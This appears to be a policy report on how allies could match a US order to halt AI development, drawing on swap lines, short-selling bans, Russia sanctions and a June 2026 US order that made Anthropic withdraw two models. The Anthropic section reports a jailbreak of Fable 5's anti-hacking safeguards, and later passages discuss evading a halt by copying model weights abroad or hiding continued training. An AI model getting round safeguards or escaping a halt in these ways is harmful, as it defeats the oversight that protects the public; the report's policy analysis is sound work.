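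Lending through the swap lines peaked at $583 billion in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). The foreign central banks repaid everything.

Congress did not vote on the swap lines. The Fed relied on its ordinary authority to buy and sell in financial markets, and each partner central bank needed only the approval of its own policy board or executives. Perry (2020), in *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, objects that this took the Fed into foreign affairs without democratic approval. Perry argues that the Fed should instead use its emergency powers, which carry stricter transparency requirements. An American official who promised an ally help in return for a matching order to halt AI development might face a similar objection.

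The United States would probably have to promise something, since the ally would be giving up revenue. It could offer chips, or priority access to other American models while the local data centre stood idle. The swap lines suggest that such help can be quick to arrange when both sides gain. They also show how hard it is to make allies confident that the help will continue. The Fed has had standing lines with five central banks since 2013, but foreign officials were asking whether it would still lend after Jerome Powell's term as chairman ended in May 2026, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*

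### Britain helps Italy for one day

When share prices collapsed again in March 2020, European regulators had common rules for short selling. A 2012 EU regulation let each national regulator ban it temporarily without permission from the EU's markets authority. On 12 March the Italian regulator, CONSOB, banned short selling in 85 shares that had fallen by more than 10% that day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *ESMA and CONSOB Requiring Temporary Precautionary Measures on Net Short Positions* (2020).

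Many Italian and Spanish shares also trade in London, so both countries' regulators asked Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA, for help. Law360's *FCA Bans Short Selling Of Italian And Spanish Shares* (2020) reports that on Friday the FCA banned short selling in more than 150 of these shares for the day. This closely resembles an ally matching a national order to halt AI development, because regulators asked a foreign counterpart to stop an activity that could otherwise have continued in its country, and it did so by the next morning.

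Britain did not ban short selling in British shares, however. The FCA said it had no evidence that short sellers were driving the fall in the market. Germany also declined to ban it. Belgium, France, Italy and Spain went further on 17 March with bans that lasted a month or more after extensions, and Austria and Greece joined them. All six ended their bans on 18 May. Britain had been the first country to act in 2008, but it had also refused to impose a ban in August 2011, when Belgium, France, Italy and Spain banned short selling in financial shares (City AM's *FSA*).

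The FCA was willing to help Italy for a day, although it didn't think Britain needed a ban. The EU regulation, which still applied in Britain during the Brexit transition, let a regulator act if it was satisfied that the measure was necessary to assist its counterpart in another country. The FCA justified its decision on that ground, pointing to similar price falls in London and the amount of trading there (Sharecast's *FCA temporarily bans short selling of Italian, Spanish stocks*, 2020).

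A British AI law could include the same ground. The minister could then order a pause of a few days after finding it necessary to help a named ally whose own halt was already in force, without having to find that the model endangered Britain.

### Whether an AI halt could move as fast

Officials in 2008 mostly had the powers they needed. Britain and France have emergency powers that might support a matching halt order, though lawyers could dispute that. Japan has no such powers, so it could not act as quickly even if its government were willing.

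The central bankers also knew each other well. They meet every couple of months in Basel, and the former Fed governor Laurence Meyer told Lanman that constant communication made a joint decision less difficult than it might seem. Allied AI safety institutes have some similar contact, but their scientists can't order a shutdown. The ministers who could order one may never have discussed doing so, and they would also have to consult colleagues responsible for defence, industry and foreign affairs.

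In 2008, everyone could see that banks were in trouble, and regulators in Sydney and London saw the same share prices. By contrast, the evidence that an unreleased model is dangerous might consist of a few test results held by the company and the US government. If an AI system had just disabled hospitals in several countries, allies could see the harm for themselves. But they might still misjudge its cause, as regulators seem to have done with the falling share prices in 2008.

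Regulators expected short-selling bans to protect their own markets, and central banks cut rates to help their own economies. Waiting to ban short selling was risky because short sellers might move to any market that stayed open. The clearest difference with an AI halt is that it would lack such a benefit for the country that copied it. An ally that waited to halt an AI project might gain investment, jobs and a better model. It would have a strong reason to hurry only if it thought the machines on its soil endangered its own people. After a visible disaster, a matching order within days is plausible. If only American officials considered a training run dangerous, an ally may take closer to the nine months or more that Japan and the Netherlands took to match American controls on chip-making equipment.

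## Sanctions and export controls against Russia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 led to the largest recent case of allies issuing matching orders. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) counts 45 jurisdictions that adopted their own sanctions packages. Unlike the short-selling bans of 2008, these orders had an obvious cost for the countries issuing them, whose companies lost a large market. Governments froze Russian money within days, and the freeze has held for almost five years. They issued export bans nearly as quickly, but Russia found other suppliers for many of the banned goods.

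### Three weeks in February and March

On 21 February President Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. The next day the United States froze the assets of two Russian state banks and Britain sanctioned five banks. The EU sanctioned three on 23 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. That day the United States and Britain also sanctioned VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, and new American export controls took effect.

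Some of these orders took effect only after a delay. On 24 February the United States ordered American banks to close the accounts that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, used for dollar payments, but the order took effect on 26 March (Federal Register, 2022). This left 30 days to finish payments already under way.

On Saturday 26 February, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission promised two bigger measures "within the coming days". They would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to undermine the sanctions, and remove selected banks from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments (European Commission, *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). Japan said on Sunday that it would do the same (US Trade Monitor, *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT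 & Russia's Central Bank*, 2022).

Russia had more than $640 billion in reserves. Much of that money existed on the computers of Western central banks, according to Anchorage Daily News' *White House, European allies prepare to target Russia's central bank* (2022). Overnight from Sunday to Monday, the EU banned transactions with the Russian central bank, and the United States followed on Monday, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). The allies had turned their promise into law in about two days, and markets were closed for most of that time, so Russia had little chance to move the money.

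| Issuer | Reserve freeze in force (2022) | Days after the joint statement | Main export controls in force (2022) | Days after the American rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 28 February | 2 | 24 February | 0 |
| EU | 28 February | 2 | 26 February | 2 |
| Britain | 1 March | 3 | 1 March | 5 |
| Japan | 1 March | 3 | 18 March | 22 |
| Switzerland | 4 March | 6 | 4 March | 8 |

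Switzerland at first refused to adopt the EU's sanctions and promised only to stop people from using the country to evade them. After criticism at home and abroad, it agreed on 28 February to adopt them. Japan froze Russia's reserves almost as fast as its allies did but took three weeks to put its export controls into force, because officials had to amend detailed lists of goods. A similar delay after a halt order would give the hypothetical company three more weeks to train on its Japanese machines.

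Removing banks from SWIFT took longer than freezing the reserves. The EU named seven banks on 2 March, as Ito notes in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (2026), and the ban took effect on 12 March, two weeks after the leaders promised it. Sberbank and Gazprombank were not among the seven, because European countries used them to pay for Russian energy. The Treasury also authorised some energy payments on the day it froze the reserves. Allies that matched a halt order would probably also seek exemptions for what they depended on most, such as a model their hospitals use.

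### Laws that were ready

None of these governments needed a new statute to begin. The American freeze relied on an executive order from April 2021, and the EU amended a regulation adopted in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Britain used a general sanctions law it had passed in 2018, and Japan used its foreign exchange law.

The Swiss statute lets the government adopt sanctions imposed by the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners, if the sanctions serve to uphold international law. This is especially relevant to a halt order because the government can act because a partner has acted, without first showing that Switzerland itself is in danger.

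Britain created a similar shortcut during the crisis. A law that took two weeks to pass lets a minister use an urgent procedure to sanction someone whom the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already sanctioned, if using the procedure is in the public interest. The listing lasts 56 days, and the minister can extend it once for another 56. After that it has to meet the ordinary legal test. The law came into force on 15 March, and the Foreign Secretary used the procedure that day against more than 350 people and organisations.

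This is probably the best existing template for a British statute on AI halts. Under such a statute, a minister could pause a data centre for 56 days because the United States had ordered the developer to stop, and British experts could examine the model in that time. The short-selling rule that let Britain help Italy in 2020 was based on the same idea, but Britain used it for only a day.

Officials had also been preparing for months. Before the invasion, the United States warned its allies about it, shared intelligence and worked with European officials on export controls. On 3 February the Commerce Department reorganised its rules on foreign-made goods, when lawyers already expected new restrictions on Russia, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions*. Three weeks later the department used the new structure for its restrictions on Russia.

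Preparation would not have been enough without the invasion, which anyone could watch on television. The measures also targeted a hostile state. To enforce an American halt order, allies would instead have to act against a company that is based in a friendly country and employs their citizens.

### The American rule on foreign-made goods

The United States also gave other countries a commercial reason to issue matching controls. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can need an American export licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. On 24 February the Commerce Department applied this rule to a wide range of goods going to Russia and said it would normally refuse the licences. A factory in Germany or Japan could therefore have needed the American government's permission to sell its own products to Russia.

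But the rule exempted countries "committed to implementing substantially similar export controls", even if they had not yet done so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) put 32 countries on the first list: the EU's 27 members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Companies in those countries would mostly deal with their own regulators.

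South Korea was not on the list, although it is one of the world's main chip producers. It announced on 28 February that it would ban strategic exports to Russia, and had negotiated an exemption by 4 March. The timing suggests that the rule helped to persuade South Korea, though its government was also under diplomatic pressure. Switzerland received an exemption in April.

A commitment did not stop trade immediately. South Korea and Taiwan still reported meaningful exports of high-priority goods to Russia until early 2023, as Risinger and Hilgenstock found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026). (Those are 50 types of goods, including chips and machine tools, that the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan all consider critical to Russia's war.)

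The United States could attach a similar rule to a halt order, because almost all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or tools. The Commerce Department could require a licence for any new chip, spare part or software update going to the developer's foreign data centres. It could exempt data centres in countries that had promised a matching order, which would pressure hesitant host states from the first day. Like the chip-equipment controls, the rule would not switch off machines already installed.

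### How much still reached Russia

Researchers disagree about how much of the banned trade continued, partly because they use different records. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs data, which show both where a product was made and which country shipped it. The paper compared imports that a country had banned with those it had not, before and after the invasion. Chupilkin and colleagues also used customs data but followed trademarks, because factories in China and other neutral countries make many Western-branded goods.

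Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so the newest studies rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. Ito used these figures up to 2024, and the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, has used them to follow high-priority goods into 2025. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) warn in the April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that this method undercounts evasion, since countries under Western pressure have a reason to hide their sales.

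| Study | Fall in direct trade | Effect on Russia's total supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egorov and colleagues | 55% for banned combinations of product and country | Imports of the sanctioned products down 27% through 2023 |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | About 70% for Western trademarks | Intermediaries replaced about a fifth of the lost industrial and dual-use goods, and neutral brands another 23–40% |
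| Ito | 73% for EU exports of sanctioned goods, and 93% for high-priority goods | Other suppliers offset about half of the EU's drop in 2022 and almost all of its drop in 2023 |
| Risinger and colleagues | Almost 100% for high-priority goods from sanctioning countries | Imports of high-priority goods down by more than half |

Every study found that direct trade collapsed, but the total supply fell by much less. The KSE Institute's figure of more than half may be too optimistic. Its earlier study, which used transaction-level Russian data, found that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*. Some of the difference probably comes from sales that exporting countries did not report.

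The studies also differ on where the replacements came from. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150%, and that about two-thirds of the increase was goods made in the sanctioning countries. Ito found little rerouting through neutral countries. When a neutral country bought 1% more of a sanctioned product from the EU, its sales of that product to Russia rose by only about 0.02%. Ito concluded that Russia had mostly switched to new suppliers.

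Egorov and colleagues have better evidence, because their customs records list the country of origin, which Ito's data omit. But their data end in 2023, and Russia has relied less on rerouting since then. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko 2026) estimates that producers outside the sanctioning countries now supply about 67% of Russia's high-priority imports, up from 55% in 2023. Western goods sent through third countries have fallen from 21% to 16% of these imports, and goods that Western companies make abroad have fallen from 18% to 13%.

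China has become by far the most important supplier of Russia's high-priority imports, providing 75–85% of them, up from 25–30% before the war. But Russia has struggled to find substitutes for the most sensitive chips, and Hong Kong, a large re-export centre, has become the main source of the ones it still gets.

Russia adapted quickly, and apparently began before the sanctions. Its imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands were about $20 million a month in 2021, but jumped to $63 million that December. In the second month after the bans, traders in neutral countries began to take a larger share of the trade in Western brands, and their share levelled off at almost 40% in mid-2023.

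The replacements were expensive. Controlled goods cost Russia 75% more in 2024 than in 2021, while prices of other imports did not change, according to a Bank of Finland study covered in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13% fewer. By 2025 it was paying about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods. Egorov and colleagues also found that Russian companies that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue.

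Export controls can hurt an army even when some goods get through, because an army needs a constant supply of parts. They may be less effective against an AI developer, which needs a large number of chips once and might pay double for them to finish a valuable model.

### Pressure on third countries

The United States closed one gap in its new export controls on 2 March, when it extended them to Belarus, Russia's closest ally, six days after imposing them on Russia, according to *Sweeping Export Controls on Russia and Belarus Reach New Heights* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2022). The United States took nearly two years to act strongly against banks in neutral countries.

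In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. India's sales of one group of electronics to Russia grew from at most $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. A senior Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in a July letter. Risinger and colleagues treat the fall in sales as evidence that the threat of sanctions was powerful, although a single country's monthly figures can't rule out other causes.

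Chinese suppliers did not respond in the same way. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the suppliers' prices, though they might have charged Russia more for the risk if the threat had made them more cautious. An economic model in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* gives some support to the American approach. In its simulations, tighter controls by the original sanctioning countries made evasion more attractive, while penalties on third countries reduced evasion.

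More recent declines are harder to interpret. Russia's parallel imports, meaning Western goods brought in without the brand owner's permission, fell by almost half in 2025. But The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports that Russia itself had tightened checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan, leaving up to 10% of all Russia's imports stuck at the border.

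The most useful precedent for a halt order is the threat to cut banks off from dollars. A data centre in a neutral country has to pay for electricity and equipment, and its bank would probably not want to lose access to dollars over one customer. The threat would work less well in a country with its own chips and a government willing to pay.

### Vetoes, renewals and a change of president

The EU's sanctions have lasted, although any one of its 27 governments could have ended many of them. All member states must agree to renew the main economic measures every six months and to adopt any new package. In July 2026 the EU agreed its 21st package only after making a concession to Greece, whose companies operate many gas tankers. The concession lets European companies keep transferring Russian liquefied gas bound for other continents for another year, and the exemption renews automatically, according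 to the *Sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

By late 2025 European officials worried that a veto could force them to return Russia's frozen reserves, as Mondaq's *EU Fast Tracks New Russia and Belarus Sanctions* explains. On 12 December the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which keeps the money frozen under an emergency clause for serious economic difficulties. The clause requires only a qualified majority, so the EU could bypass Hungary, the government most likely to object, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the money would stay frozen even if the ordinary sanctions lapsed.

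The legal basis may be insecure. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) objects that the regulation is foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers by using an economic clause. If a court agreed, the EU would again depend on unanimous renewals. Governments that match a halt order should therefore decide at the start whether their order will lapse without regular votes to renew it or continue until they vote to end it. The second option is much harder for a single dissenter to undo, but it is risky if the original evidence turns out to be wrong.

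The United States has been a less reliable partner since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That December, the Atlantic Council's *The Russian economy in 2025* (2025) described sanctions as more fractured. According to NV, the original draft of an American-backed peace plan would have released Russia's frozen reserves. The EU held about $247 billion of them and refused to let the United States decide what happened to them.

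The EU sanctioned another 12 people and 101 organisations on 16 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026). Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026) reported that the Commission proposed a further package a week later. But the EU took more than four years to sanction nearly all of Russia's major banks.

If a new American president cancelled a halt order, Britain and France could likewise keep their own machines switched off. But the company would regain the 40% of its computing power that is in the United States and could resume training there.

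### Computing clusters and copied weights

The freeze on Russia's reserves worked because the money was recorded in the accounts of a few institutions that obeyed local law. Most of the frozen money in the EU is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear only had to stop carrying out Russia's instructions, and there was no second copy of the money elsewhere. But the allies froze only about $300 billion, less than half of Russia's reserves. Most of the rest was in Chinese currency or in gold stored in Russia.

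A large computing cluster is fairly similar to a reserve account, because it is easy to find and hard to move. If a cloud company owns the machines, it can suspend the developer's access, much as Euroclear stopped serving the Russian central bank. If the developer owns them, officials have to shut them down, which is slower but still involves only a few sites.

The work on the cluster is easier to move, since engineers can resume it from a saved copy in another country, just as Russian buyers turned to China. How much work continues despite the order would then depend on the number of suitable clusters outside the participating countries. There are few enough of these clusters for governments to monitor, whereas traders in dozens of countries can sell ball bearings.

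Copied weights are more like the small goods, but harder to stop. Someone has to buy and ship every chip that goes into a Russian missile, so a ban that blocks half the chips means fewer missiles. Copying weights costs almost nothing and leaves no customs record, so blocking half the copies would achieve very little. Control over clusters would still make further training difficult and limit how many people a copy could serve.

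Secrecy would matter more for an order to halt AI development than it did for the 2022 sanctions. The allies announced the freeze on Russia's reserves about two days before it became law, and it still worked. But a developer with two days' warning could copy its model weights to any country.

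## The June 2026 United States order against Anthropic's models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all users worldwide because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. No other case comes as close to showing how a halt order might work abroad. The shutdown took hours, and no ally had to enforce anything because one company in San Francisco controlled access to both models and obeyed. Several allied governments then objected, and G7 leaders meeting in France the following week discussed how to regain access.

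### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Security researchers use the term jailbreaking for getting round such safeguards.

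On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through a cloud service. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

| Washington time, Friday 12 June | Event |
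| --- | --- |
| Morning | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success |
| 1pm | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick |
| 9:26pm | Amazon's cloud unit posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

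Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ended. The written order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the shutdown then took less than five hours. The time of Amazon's notice comes from a copy of it in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off all users worldwide.

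On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

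In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release and to give the officials computing power for research. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

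### Export law as a shutdown power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

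The procedure is very fast. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. Leaving them out saved time but gave the diplomats who deal with allies no formal say.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

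Both grounds are open to challenge. People use Anthropic's models over the internet, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when Lutnick lifted the controls.

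Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, though the order might well have been unlawful. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". A government may not need a perfect statute to get a fast halt if the company fears the penalties more than losing a few weeks' revenue.

For the hypothetical developer with a data centre in Wales, a letter like this could do more than the AI Kill Switch bill, because export controls cover transfers within foreign countries and carry criminal penalties. Such a letter could arguably make it illegal for the Californian parent to let its British engineers use weights that are already in Wales.

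### Whether the order was justified

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave the public those abilities through Fable 5, hostile governments could use them too. Lutnick wrote that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation, not on a phone call.

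Anthropic replied that the letter contained no technical details and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day. In later tests, it found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic argued that if a jailbreak like this was enough to recall a product, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

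Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

On the public evidence, the critics have the better technical argument, although Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and gave Moussouris the report. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that the department assesses such risks at that centre. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's experts rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied.

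But officials had about a day to decide and could not know how much further the jailbreak went. An 18-day pause while experts checked is not obviously unreasonable, and it resembles the provisional relief in insolvency cases. The exemption for Americans is the weaker part of the government's position. Americans could also misuse a jailbreak, and a foreign spy could probably find an American account to use.

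### One company with every copy

Anthropic sold access to its models but did not give customers the weights, so it could cut off a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in Chicago. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". British, French and Japanese officials did not have to approve the cutoff at Amazon's data centres in London, Paris and Tokyo. The public law rule never came up because nobody went to court to enforce the order.

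Leakage was apparently close to zero for the two models. But if Anthropic is right about the other models, the order did little to prevent the kind of hacking described in Amazon's report, because anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws.

Stopping a training run this way would be harder. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models but did not tell Anthropic to stop developing others, and its American staff could keep working. Users also notice at once when a public service goes offline, whereas a company could keep a training run in Wales going while claiming to have stopped it.

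Anthropic's cooperation had limits too. It refused a request on Friday morning but obeyed an order that evening, so the threat of penalties seems to have changed its decision. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and a dispute with the government could have jeopardized the sale. It also called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon. A developer told to abandon its most valuable project for a year would have much more reason to resist, especially if a foreign government offered to host it.

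Finally, no independent company abroad seems to have had a copy of the weights. If Anthropic had licensed them to a French cloud company that ran the model itself, Anthropic would have needed that company's cooperation to comply with the order or, failing that, a French authority's help.

### Allies ask for access back

No public account mentions American officials consulting allies before the order. The officials had most of a day between Amazon's warning and the letter, enough time to warn London as they had done over Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

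Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. They were using Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released for that kind of work.

On Sunday 14 June, the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded that the security risk was a shared challenge and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

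Britain was the most restrained. Its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and watching closely, but she would not comment on American export decisions. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records some sympathy for the order. One peer defended it because American companies had lost access too. Another said the institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, and asked for a British power to delay dangerous models. The minister did not dispute that finding, but she preferred to leave AI to each industry's existing regulators.

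The G7 summit opened in Évian on 15 June, and allied officials raised the matter with Lutnick around the opening dinner, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. They discussed a scheme to give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shutdown. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said European access was in both sides' interest, but also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

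The summit produced no binding agreement on access. In its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 asks finance ministers and cyber experts to study frontier AI and does not mention the American order. Macron announced in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) that several democracies would build a platform for common standards on frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the plan.

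Nobody asked these governments to issue a matching order, so their reaction is only indirect evidence of how they would have responded to such a request. Their reaction is not very encouraging, since most of them wanted the models back before anyone had settled whether the danger was real. But they had seen little of the evidence, and the order treated them like adversaries. They would probably have resisted less if the order had applied equally to Americans and come with test results that allied experts could check.

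### Plans for independence from American models

The order also strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, chips and data under a country's own control. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined these calls. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko asked ministers to fund a British model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars.

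Much of the spending was already planned. The British minister pointed to £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware, and the European Commission had recently proposed large AI computing centres. The order gave governments a new reason for such programmes but does not seem to have started them.

Some critics expect foreign users to turn to Chinese models instead. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made up about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Their share was below 2% in late 2024. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, but customers who fear another American shutdown have one more reason to switch.

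If allies do reduce their dependence, the next American order will work less well. The United States could shut down Fable 5 in France because France had no copy of its own. After June 2026, a French government might insist on having the weights of any important model in a French data centre, run by a French company. Washington would then need the French government's consent to turn the model off there.

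### Sharing models with allies since June

Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

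In October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). In June, British experts had already tested both models and could form their own view of the danger. If the framework closed off that access, British ministers would have to rely on American evidence when deciding whether to stop a model under a future halt order, and they would probably take longer to agree.

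## How governments have convinced allies with intelligence and technical evidence

A British minister who received an American halt order would want to see the evidence behind it, which the Americans might not want to share. Test results can reveal how a developer builds its models, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help someone else reproduce it. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their own secrets. In the three best-known cases since 2003, allies reacted very differently to claims they couldn't fully check.

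### Iraq, Salisbury and Ukraine

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted telephone calls, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers had interviewed him and mostly kept the Americans away from him, so the US government was itself relying on secondhand information.

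UN inspectors were already in Iraq and could test some of the other claims. The Americans had given the International Atomic Energy Agency copies of letters about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger, and a month later the agency's head announced that the letters were not authentic. Inspectors also visited sites that American intelligence had suggested and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. These findings did not change the American decision to go to war. France and Germany opposed the war, while Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops. American investigators later found no stockpiles either.

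Britain had stronger evidence in March 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament on 12 March that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. A French government spokesman initially wanted firmer proof, but President Macron endorsed the British conclusion a day later. By the end of the month, more than 20 countries had expelled about 150 Russian officials.

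Britain had also asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to test samples. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison on 12 April but did not say who had made it. Allies had ordered most of the expulsions more than two weeks earlier, but they knew then that Britain had invited an independent check that could have embarrassed it.

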